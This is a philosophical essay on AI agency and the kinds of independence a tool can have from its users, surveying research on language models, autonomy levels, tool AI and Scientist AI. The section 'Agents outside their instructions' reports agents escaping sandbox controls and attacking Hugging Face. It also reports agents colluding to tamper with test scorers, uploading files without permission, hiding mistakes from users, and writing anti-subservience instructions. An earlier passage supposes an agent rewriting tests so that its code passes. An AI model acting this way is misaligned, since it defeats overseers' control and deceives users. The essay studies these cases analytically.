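In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for that weaker kind of agency. They examine whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, which they think requires both internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act on them.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the case for representation in language models strong. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained small programs, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a probe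 might compute the board from traces of the moves. So researchers also edit the internal activity, for instance to turn a black square white, and check whether the model's next move changes to suit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein argue from such experiments that the model uses its representations to choose moves. They also report that when the training games began with only three of the four possible opening moves, the model did just as well on games that began with the fourth, which it couldn't have memorized.

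They add that training resembles natural selection, since it keeps whatever internal arrangements reduce error. On some theories, such a history gives an internal state the function of representing something. This challenges Barandiaran and Almendros's complaint that a model's training goal comes from outside, because natural selection is also outside the bacterium it shapes. An enactivist would answer that the bacterium's norms come from what keeps it alive now, not from its ancestry. The two sides therefore disagree about where purposes come from, and learning more about how language models work may not settle the question.

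Desires are harder to establish than representations. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split some money and neither player gets anything if the responder refuses. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had earlier played the responder. A later version based on GPT-4 didn't change its offers, but it asked for less as responder after playing the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests an ability to reason about other players. It might equally show that earlier text in a conversation influences the next answer.

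Goldstein and Levinstein consider this sensitivity to wording the most serious threat to their case. If a model behaves very differently when a question changes slightly, it is hard to attribute any settled goal to it. They sketch two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the variation, and the inconsistent answers are evidence that the model is lying, not that it lacks beliefs. The second reply needs independent support, because a hidden goal can explain away almost any inconsistency. Researchers might find such support inside the model, which they can inspect far more completely than a brain. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the data on action "remains inconclusive".

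The case for agency is easier to make for systems built to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories, partly because their designers give them representations in ordinary language that work much as beliefs and desires do in everyday explanations. The agent booking the Lisbon trip might keep a file that reads "budget 600 euros; no flights before nine". If someone changed "nine" to "noon", the agent would choose differently, as a person would if her wishes changed.

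Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rejects this kind of conclusion. He argues that a learned mapping from inputs to probabilities fully describes how a language model works, that drawing a word at random from those probabilities isn't a choice, and that the model's intentionality is only derived. He is right about randomness, since a roulette wheel doesn't choose a number. But a complete low-level description doesn't rule out a true higher-level one. A cell-by-cell description of a chess player's brain wouldn't show that she has no plan. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, identify a related mistake, the "redescription fallacy", of inferring that a model can only predict words because it was first trained to do so. Keshet is also discussing the agency that moral responsibility requires, which includes standing by one's commitments. A system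 could lack that and still want something in the thinner sense.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews some of the same debate and finds no strong evidence of genuine intentionality or agency in these systems. This conclusion is less favorable to AI agency than Goldstein and Levinstein's, but both leave the evidence about action incomplete. Even if Goldstein and Levinstein are right, that does not refute Barandiaran and Almendros. The Lisbon agent might want a cheap flight, in the sense that this goal explains what it does, and still have no stake in the flight beyond what its user and makers have given it.

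### Agents and devices

Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two families of hypotheses about a system whose inputs and outputs an observer has recorded. A device hypothesis is a rule that says what the system does in response to what it has observed. An agent hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best available action towards it. If the observer starts with no preference between the families, Bayes' rule gives

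P(agent | record) = M₁ / (M₁ + M₂).

Here M₁ is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the recorded outputs, and M₂ is the same average for the device hypotheses. In the most general version, hypotheses with shorter descriptions get more weight. A system then looks like an agent when describing its goal is a shorter way to predict its behaviour than any list of reactions.

Orseau and colleagues compared two explanations for the movements of a triangle on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. One was that the triangle was a device, which could react only to its own last move and to what was directly in front of it. The other was that it was an agent heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A 66-step route to the blue balloon, which it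 could have reached in 36, still strongly favoured an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. Running in circles and following the walls both favoured a device, although a casual observer might have said that the triangle following the walls wanted to avoid them.

A toy case with invented numbers shows how the evidence builds up. Suppose a robot meets four obstacles on its way to a door, and each time makes the move that takes it around the obstacle. The device hypothesis is that it picks one of four directions at random, so it gives each of these moves a probability of 0.25. The agent hypothesis is that the robot is heading for the door, and it gives each move a probability of 0.9. Each move is then 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6 times as likely if the robot is an agent. If the moves are independent under each hypothesis, we multiply:

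likelihood ratio = 3.6⁴ ≈ 168.

Someone who started with odds of 1 to 10 that the robot was an agent should now put the odds at 168 × 1/10, or about 17 to 1.

The result depends on which rival hypothesis is tested. Suppose the rule "when blocked, turn right" also gives each of the four moves a probability of 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 10. To separate the two hypotheses, an experimenter would have to place an obstacle where turning right leads away from the door.

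By this method, the cane and the notebook are devices, because "it goes where the hand pushes it" and "it shows what Otto wrote" predict everything they do. The software agent is probably an agent. The writing assistant could be classed as either, since a full list of its reactions would be immense, but no short statement of a goal predicts its words very well. The navigation app is an agent by this test, because "get the driver there quickly" replaces a huge table of positions and turns, but it is also clearly a tool. Something can therefore be both an agent and a tool, just as the landlord's expert could be an agent and still be a means to his ends.

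### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as if its goal were to stop the water, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (the rule that maps its observations to its actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

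Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

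If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 here. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the advantage becomes −0.4, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left after enough trials to learn this. The same should happen if the experimenter leaves the cheese alone and changes the ice so that p = 0.25. A mouse that had only learned a habit of turning right would keep turning right in both cases.

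Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder, so it fails. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. For most systems that developers train by trial and error and then freeze, they likewise conclude that the training process is the agent and the finished product generally isn't. On this view, much of a simple machine's apparent purpose belongs to the people or the process that made it, which is close to what Barandiaran and Almendros say about language models.

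The cane and the notebook fail the test for the same reason as the rock. The navigation app passes when a bridge closes. The road it was recommending no longer gets the driver there quickly, and the app, once informed, recommends another. But it fails if the driver misreads the arrows and always turns the opposite way. The app works out a new route after every wrong turn, but never starts showing her a left arrow when it needs her to go right. A friend in the passenger seat would probably have noticed the pattern by the third junction. Similarly, a writer might start using an assistant's suggestions as a list of phrases to avoid. An assistant that was trying to shape her text would begin suggesting the phrases it wanted to keep out, while an ordinary one would keep completing her sentences as before.

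A software agent can pass the test that these tools fail. Suppose a fault on an airline's site makes the "confirm" button cancel the booking. An agent that reads the next page, finds no booking and tries the other button has adapted to a change in what its action does, without anyone retraining its model. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the same ability on a smaller scale, when a few examples in a prompt change how a model answers later questions. The agent passes if its policy is the rule for choosing a click from the current page, which has changed, but fails if its policy is the rule for choosing an action from its entire record, which has stayed the same.

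### Bohr's stick

According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), every test of agency depends on choices like this one. An observer has to decide where the system ends, which causes to consider, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. Without some restriction on goals, an observer could even attribute to a rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary problem with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person acting and observing, or as something outside her, depending on how she is using it. The same question applies to Merleau-Ponty's cane.

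Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Someone who asks whether a tool is independent of its user has already made some of them. She has drawn a boundary between the user and the tool, and she is interested in goals the user might not share. These choices aren't arbitrary for her purpose, though they won't suit a biologist studying bacteria. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles should guide the choice, and mention predictive power as a candidate. Asking whether a tool is independent of its user doesn't settle whether a software agent is only the model or also includes the program that runs it and the files and services it consults.

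### Digital Andy

A system built by three philosophers shows how much can depend on that boundary. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether a language model could have something like Otto's notebook. They split 58 of Andy Clark's publications, almost a million words in total, into 7,931 paragraphs. An embedding model turned each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.

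When someone types a question, a program called the Digital Andy App gets a list of numbers for the question, fetches the 20 paragraphs whose lists are closest, and puts them in a prompt with the question. It sends the prompt to the OpenAI language model GPT-3.5, with an instruction to answer as Clark. Smart and colleagues use "Digital Andy" to mean the model combined with the retrieved text, but not the app.

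Asked "Who is Otto?", the plain model gave the Germanic origins of the name, while Digital Andy, which had the database, described the man with the notebook. But the model also got this right without the database when the researchers told it to impersonate Clark, so it must have learned some of his philosophy in training. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem, and they don't think it is fatal. If Inga, who remembers where the museum is, looks up the address in a notebook anyway, the notebook still guides her on that occasion. In the same way, the database can guide the model as long as the model uses what it retrieves. Their best evidence is that the model could answer questions about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when the app had fetched the right paragraph.

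Smart and colleagues take the "agency problem" more seriously. Otto opens his notebook himself, because he wants to see an exhibition. Digital Andy never decides to look anything up, since the app searches the database before the model receives the question. The app also collects the answer and shows it to the user, so we could just as well say that the model extends the app. When they asked Digital Andy about this, it answered that Otto's mind could still be extended if someone else, George, looked things up for him. They replied that George would have to be acting on Otto's request or anticipating his needs, and the app does neither for the model. They concluded that Digital Andy isn't an extended system in its own right, but they say in a note that they disagree about how much the agency problem matters and that the paper presents Smart's view.

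Smart and colleagues saw that newer systems might avoid the problem. In "active" retrieval, a model consults an outside store only when the probabilities it gives to the words of a first answer suggest that the answer will be poor. Other models call a calculator or search the web without explicit instructions. By 2026 this had become the textbook design. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such a system as a language model plus a "harness", the code that surrounds the model and runs its commands. The model's output determines whether a search happens and what it looks for, and the harness carries it out.

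This answers the objection that something else triggers the search, but the harness still starts and ends each turn, as the app did. If we count the harness as part of the agent, we could also have counted the app as part of Digital Andy, which would then have triggered its own searches all along. The agency problem was therefore partly a result of where Smart and colleagues drew the boundary. But the newer design is different wherever we draw it, because the app ran the same kind of search for every question, whereas an agent planning a trip may search because of what it found a minute ago.

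If that is enough, tools can have extensions of their own. Suppose the Lisbon agent keeps a file of notes on the flights it has ruled out. The agent consults the file whenever it is relevant, can access it easily and acts on it without further checks. It also wrote the entries itself, whereas Digital Andy did not write Clark's books. Clark and Chalmers listed roughly these features for Otto's notebook. If the notebook extends Otto's memory, the file plausibly extends the agent's. It is much less plausible that the file extends the memory of the traveller, who never opens it. In Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation, the software would take the place of A. Anyone who doubts that the software has a mind to extend can follow Smart and colleagues' suggestion and call this extended computation.

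Triggering a search is weak evidence of agency, since a thermostat triggers a boiler. Otto's search was his because he made it to find the museum, and we need some reason to think that a model searches to find something out. Kenton and colleagues' test suggests an experiment in which researchers secretly make the search tool return irrelevant pages and leave the agent a slower but reliable alternative, such as the airlines' own timetables. An agent that kept searching and used whatever came back would resemble the mouse that always turns right. If the agent instead switched to the timetables without being told to, that would be good evidence that it had been searching to find the answer.

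## In what ways can a tool act independently of its users?

A tool can be autonomous in at least four ways. It can run without its user's input, choose the means to her ends, have ends she didn't give it, or be controlled by someone else, such as its maker, who has the power to direct, change or withdraw it. An agent planning a trip that abandons a useless search tool and uses the airlines' timetables instead has chosen its own means, but the traveller still chose the trip. Someone who calls an agent "autonomous" may mean that it works without its user, or that it works for something she doesn't want.

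### Taking the kinds apart

A thermostat can keep a house at 19 degrees all night without input, but it isn't independent in any other way. The householder chose the temperature, and the thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. An offline navigation app, by contrast, does nothing until the driver enters a destination, but then it chooses one route out of thousands.

Pursuing ends other than the user's and answering to someone else usually go together. When a shop provides an assistant that steers customers towards the most profitable products, the aim is the shop's, and only the shop can change it. But a tool can answer to someone else and still do exactly what its user wants. An e-book turns the page whenever its reader taps it, even though the shop that sold it may be able to delete it remotely.

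A software agent could do things that nobody wanted it to do, even when only its user can direct it. Suppose a programmer copies a language model to her own computer, disconnects the computer from the internet so that nobody else can direct the model, and has an agent built on it repair a faulty program. If training rewarded the model for passing automatic tests, the agent may rewrite the tests so that the faulty program passes. The programmer didn't ask for that, and the model's makers didn't want it.

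A tool can serve a goal its user doesn't share without choosing how to pursue it. For example, an old printer might refuse other companies' ink because its maker built it to. It acts only when someone presses a button, it has one fixed response, and its maker can no longer reach it, yet it still protects the maker's ink sales. By most tests of agency, the printer has no goals of its own, so the goal it serves is the maker's. The programmer's agent is different because no person chose the goal it is working towards.

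| Tool | Runs without input | Chooses the means | Has ends the user didn't give | Answers to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | Only if, say, an energy supplier can adjust it |
| Navigation app | Partly: it reroutes, but the driver drives | Yes | Only if it favours some roads for its maker's benefit | Usually: its maker can update it |
| Assistant whose owner sets its aims | Not necessarily | Usually | Yes | Yes |
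| Software agent | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Usually: a company runs the model |

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded the first two kinds of independence for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank, who described ten levels of automation for people operating undersea machines remotely. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, named after the role left to the user. They show how one agent, with the same model and software tools, could handle a user's request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy at each level.

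| Level | The user's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes what she selects |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both can edit the plan and divide the tasks, and she can take over any of the agent's |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for her views on sources and direction |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs something like a password or her consent to a format |
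| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only read its logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it has to ask before each step. They distinguish autonomy from agency. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator has little agency but plenty of autonomy if it processes figures in the background all day. An agent that has many software tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

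The calculator example separates running without input from choosing the means, but the five levels combine them. At higher levels, the agent works alone for longer and also takes over more of the planning. A thermostat doesn't fit on the scale because it needs its owner as rarely as a level 5 agent does but decides almost nothing. The labels can also mislead, because "consultant" refers to the user on this scale but to the AI on an older one by Morris and colleagues. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents the two scales side by side.

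Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level of autonomy by the least help it needs to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. The agent would first attempt the tasks alone. If it failed, a person would offer approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it reached that rate. This method partly measures competence, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A bad agent designed never to consult anyone would fail alone and receive a low level, even though its user can't intervene.

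The scale also doesn't measure whom the agent works for. A level 1 assistant that suggests one hotel because the hotel paid for the suggestion serves an end its user didn't give it, while a level 5 agent might do exactly what its user asked. The levels describe what developers designed, so they can understate the independence of an agent that gets around its restrictions. Feng and colleagues recognize this danger at level 4, where an agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

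### Calculating and acting

If independence is a design decision, developers could decide against it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting this possibility. In an argument reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he compares two programs that both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data they have. An "agent" then carries out the action, while a "tool" shows the user the action, its likely results and the alternatives, and she decides what to do.

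Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Nothing in it would lead it to trick a driver who prefers another route. He thought that nearly all software worked this way or could easily be made to, and that tools should be "our default picture" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One objection was that a tool might do something dangerous to collect more data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. Another objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that such people would ignore safety theories too, so the remedy was security.

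Tool AI in this sense still chooses how to reach a goal, but it doesn't run unattended. Karnofsky also expected it to have no goals of its own, which was the disputed part. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had earlier argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he treated the proposal as a kind of "planning Oracle". According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, he replied that such a system would be far from trivial to build and wasn't obviously how general AI would or should develop.

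Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on technology and statistics, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents even if people could build them. One reason is speed. If a human check takes a share *h* of the time a process needs, then making everything else instantaneous can speed the process up by at most

1 / h.

If checking takes half the time in a trading system, faster software can at most double the system's speed. If a traveller spends one minute of a ten-minute booking approving it, faster software can speed up the booking at most tenfold. As the software gets faster, waiting for her approval takes up a larger share of the total time.

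Checking a tool's choices may also stop being worth the delay. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later they mostly picked among its suggestions. By his account, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games from around 2007. Chess suits this argument, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A traveller's goal can change, so she may check a booking that an agent made correctly and realise she no longer wants to go.

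Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run will learn more than one that takes whatever it receives. He also argues that an agent can always do as well as a tool, because it can learn to only communicate when other actions don't help. But he counts even a network's choice of which part of a picture to process as an "action". Software can make such choices inside a calculation and still do nothing in the world until its user decides. So the argument is a much stronger reason to give systems more choice in how they do a task than to let them run unattended.

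By late 2026, Karnofsky had proved right that the steps can be separated, but wrong that AI systems would be tools by default. In the agents that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the model generates commands and the harness runs them. Without the harness, the model is close to Karnofsky's tool. But this separation also makes it easy to add a harness, and developers have done so on a large scale. Gwern's forecast has been more accurate, although language models first became capable largely by predicting text, which is closer to the kind of learning he expected agents to surpass.

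### Bounded services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler suggested in 2019 that advanced AI could consist of many services with bounded tasks instead of a single agent with long-term plans. One service might translate documents while another designed circuits, and people could combine them as needed. Each service could choose its methods and run unattended, but only within its task. Drexler's proposal therefore allows more automation than Karnofsky's, since nobody has to approve every action.

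In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) suggests that services belonging to different companies might organize themselves into larger systems that nobody designed. She calls this the "AI Megasystem Control Problem". Existing safety methods deal with one system at a time, so they would miss these larger ones. For example, a hotel's pricing service might respond to a travel agent's bookings while the travel agent responds to the prices, and together they could produce a pattern that neither company intended.

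Developers in 2026 divide work among agents with limited tasks, so part of Drexler's picture has come true. But most of these agents run on general-purpose models that could also do the other agents' jobs, and often only an instruction or a restriction on access keeps an agent to its task.

### The human as the only one steering

Karnofsky and Drexler wanted to limit what machines do. In their 2023 post *Cyborgism*, Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher "janus" wanted instead to join the machine more closely to a person. The post was about research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the ends people intend. Others planned to automate this research with AI assistants, but Dupuis and janus thought that improving such assistants would hasten the arrival of dangerous agents. They proposed using language models that had no goals to extend what human researchers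 could do.

They had in mind base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as helpful chatbots. Such models drift off topic and confuse fiction with fact. Dupuis and janus wanted to leave the model as it was and have the human supply the direction and coherence it lacked. They wrote that the human in such a cyborg is "the only one steering", whereas an engineer building an agent would try to fix the model's faults. Their main example was Loom, a program that displays many continuations of a text as a branching tree. The researcher follows one branch, abandons others and goes back to start new ones.

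Of the research plans in AI safety, Cyborgism is the closest to the extended mind, and it aims to prevent the third kind of independence. The model may produce surprising text, but only the researcher's preferences are supposed to guide the work. This requires more than having her make every choice. She can choose only among branches the model has produced, and the experiments with biased writing assistants found that suggestions can shift people's opinions even when people reject the wording. A model could influence her research in this way without having any goal.

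Another difficulty, which Dupuis and janus pointed out, is that nearly every way to make a tool more useful seems to make it more like an agent. Someone who wants a missile to hit its target can improve its shape or aim it better, but can't predict every gust of wind. An onboard computer that corrects the course solves this problem by giving the missile a little goal-directed behaviour. Similarly, records of how researchers steer a language model would be ideal data for training a model to steer itself.

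*The Compleat Cybornaut* reports that participants in two AI safety programmes took up cyborgism in 2023. Dupuis has since co-founded Mosaic Labs, which builds software for AI-assisted group discussions. The wider field built agents, which cyborgism had warned against. Harnesses now give models memory and access to current information, and further training keeps them on task. Together, these fill most of the gaps that Dupuis and janus wanted people to fill. Researchers still explore a model's suggestions by hand, but this hasn't replaced agents.

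### A predictor with no stake

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, has an ambitious plan for keeping AI from becoming an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to change anything. They say agency comes in degrees and depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

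Scientist AI would be highly intelligent and have no goals. Bengio and colleagues imagined scientists using it as a research tool, developers using it to help build more advanced AI safely, and companies using it as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents propose to do. They admitted that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal and reporting the results, a weakness it shares with Karnofsky's tool.

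In a follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how training might keep a model from acquiring goals. They suspect that models pick up human drives by imitating human writing, so they would label most training text as something that somebody claimed. If a forum post read "I would do anything to stay alive", the system would learn that a person had written this and try to explain why, instead of learning to continue in the same voice.

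Bengio and colleagues also propose never rewarding a prediction for what happens after people hear it. A system that forecasts elections and is rewarded whenever its forecast comes true could learn to publish forecasts that discourage one side from voting. Their system would learn only to fit a fixed body of evidence, so the effects of its predictions wouldn't change its reward.

Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate the harm that might follow. It would withhold the answer if

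ln(odds of harm if released / odds of harm if withheld) > α,

where α is a threshold that people set. Suppose the probability of some harm is 2 per cent if the system answers and 1 per cent if it doesn't. The odds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 99, so the ratio is about 2.02 and its logarithm about 0.70. With α at 0.5 the system would stay silent, and with α at 1 it would answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. One assumption is that dangerous predictors are rare among those training could produce, because causing serious harm would require many coordinated errors. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The design was still incomplete as of July 2026, when they had given requirements for the step that labels the training text but no working method.

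*AI Safety* (2026), published in September, presents Scientist AI, which was meant to replace agents, as a supervisor that forecasts the consequences of an agent's proposals, such as installing a software patch. The 2025 paper already allowed for this use. It separates the kinds of independence, since the agent runs unattended and chooses means while a predictor without ends of its own checks the choice. But somebody still has to choose α and decide which harms count, so whom the two systems answer to remains an open question.

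### Agents outside their instructions

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests inside OpenAI, AI agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

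METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the safety group Redwood Research then investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the tests, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common purpose, according to their recorded reasoning, was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators studied one week in July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

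The agents plainly ran without input and chose their own means. It is less clear whether they had goals that nobody had given them. One explanation is over-persistence, in which an agent keeps pursuing an assigned goal past the point where a sensible worker would stop. METR and Redwood's name for the main model involved, "highly-persistent internal model", fits this. An agent that has to pass a test and finds no honest way to do so may look for a dishonest one. It would still be pursuing the assigned goal, but by forbidden means.

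Some of the behaviour is harder to explain as over-persistence. According to Greenblatt, some agents deliberately ended their attempts in order to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about completing its own task would have little reason to do this, unless it had already concluded that its attempt was hopeless. The agents may have adopted a shared goal through the message board, or followed the pattern of the messages they read there. Some also did work that another agent had organized, so at least for a while they took direction from something other than the people running the test.

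The incident also weakens the case for bounded services. Each agent had its own task and environment, yet hundreds of them combined, much as Schneider feared. A defender of Drexler could fairly answer that the boundaries were badly built, but then the safety of the services depends on keeping capable agents inside their boundaries, which Drexler's proposal was supposed to make easier.

In September OpenAI published six further reports. In some of the cases, the agents seem to have taken instructions too literally. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes an agent that had correctly worked out which lakes were larger than a given size. It had been told to include a citation from the browser, so it put its own file on the internet, without asking, and planned to cite that. A badly specified task explains this almost completely. In another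 case, agents building a spreadsheet together uploaded it to a public service because they couldn't open one another's files. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that a faulty file system contributed to this. In both cases the agents chose their own means, but their behavior can be explained without assuming they had a goal the user didn't give them.

Concealment is better evidence that a tool has an end its user doesn't share, because users don't ask for mistakes to be hidden from them. While training its model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the summaries the model wrote for its own later use sometimes included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. Mediafax gives the rate as 2.15 per cent of the monitored summaries, compared with 0.27 per cent for the later GPT-6 Astra. Perhaps training had rewarded answers that looked successful, which would also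 be a bad specification. But a flawed request can explain a model's behaviour without assuming it has a separate end, while a flawed reward would explain how it acquired one.

In the strangest case, which fits neither explanation, an unreleased model inserted instructions unrelated to its task into 27 of its working summaries. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*, one included the statement that the model didn't answer to corporations or governments and should "feel no obligation to be subservient". Mediafax compares the instructions to "jailbreaks", prompts that people write to free chatbots from their rules. A model trained on such prompts can reproduce one without adopting its contents, even when, as here, the text reads like a declaration of all four kinds of independence. OpenAI found no obvious reward that would explain the behaviour,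 and called it extremely rare. To show that the model had new ends, investigators would need to find it acting on the instructions when they conflicted with its task.

OpenAI selected these cases and warned that they don't measure how often its models misbehave. It was also slow to disclose at least one incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a neglected German wiki for software developers before OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its agents had been writing to outside websites. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced those motives.

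An experiment could help distinguish agents that pursue their assigned goal too persistently from agents that pursue a goal their users didn't assign. Researchers could give agents an impossible task and tell them that reporting failure honestly would count as full success. Agents that were merely too persistent should then stop and report, since that achieves the assigned goal. If some kept trying to manipulate the scorer, persistence towards the assigned goal could not explain their behaviour.

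None of the incidents shows an agent serving its maker against its user. OpenAI was both maker and user in the July tests, and the agents disobeyed it. This fourth kind of independence is more likely to appear in ordinary products, like the glasses that recommended a wine because someone had paid for the recommendation. The company wouldn't see this as misbehaviour, which may be why reports of misalignment so rarely include it.

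### Inside or outside?

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that some AI systems already take part in people's thinking, and that tool AI, guardrails and incident reports misdescribe these systems by treating them as separate from the people who have to control them. An assistant that selects what someone reads and frames their options has affected their decision before they start to deliberate, so oversight of its output comes too late. Gutoreva et al. conclude that constraining an external system can't achieve safety, and that people should instead design the human and the AI together so that each regulates the other. For example, humans would keep responsibility for goals and judgement, and AI systems would have to indicate uncertainty and give reasons.

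Hernández-Orallo and Vold also observed that people usually portray humans and AI as separate systems whose values need aligning. But they were writing about tools without autonomy, which they placed on a continuum between fully external systems and fully internalized processes. Gutoreva and colleagues extend the point to AI safety in general, where it is much less convincing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't part of any user's thinking, so better barriers might have stopped them but better habits of reflection among users would not have.

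An AI agent can be both an extension of its user and a separate system. A researcher might develop an argument with a language model in the morning, accepting and rejecting its phrases as she goes, and the model may then be part of how she thinks. If she leaves an agent built on the same model to run her experiments overnight, that agent is a separate system, and she needs to know what it can access and how to stop it. Feng and colleagues make the related observation that an agent can be a user and in use at the same time, as when a chatbot consults a specialized medical agent on a patient's behalf.

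Gutoreva and colleagues suggest using the mutual information between a person's decisions and an AI system's decisions over time to measure how tightly the two are joined. Mutual information is how much knowing one series of decisions reveals about the other. It is the same in both directions, so a woman who obeys every suggestion could get the same score as one whose assistant has learned to predict her perfectly. Gutoreva and colleagues also suggest measuring how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This is more useful, especially if some people also reach their conclusions without the AI.

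Even a system that is part of someone's thinking can still have the fourth kind of independence. If the company behind the researcher's model changes it overnight, her reasoning may differ the next morning, and she may not notice. Careful co-regulation with the model would help her question its suggestions, but it wouldn't give her any say over the change.

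## Can the human become the machine's tool?

A researcher who plans her work around what a language model does well, and replans it when the company changes the model, is adjusting to her tool, though nobody forces her to. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that technical systems escape human control in much this way, without any machine having a will.

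Winner began with the ordinary picture of tool use, in which someone has an end in mind, chooses an instrument, uses it, and judges the result by the original end. He thought this sequence was the exception in large systems such as railways and telephone networks, because hardly anyone takes part in all of it. Most people only consume the output, while those who work inside the system tend toward what Winner called "reverse adaptation", or "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

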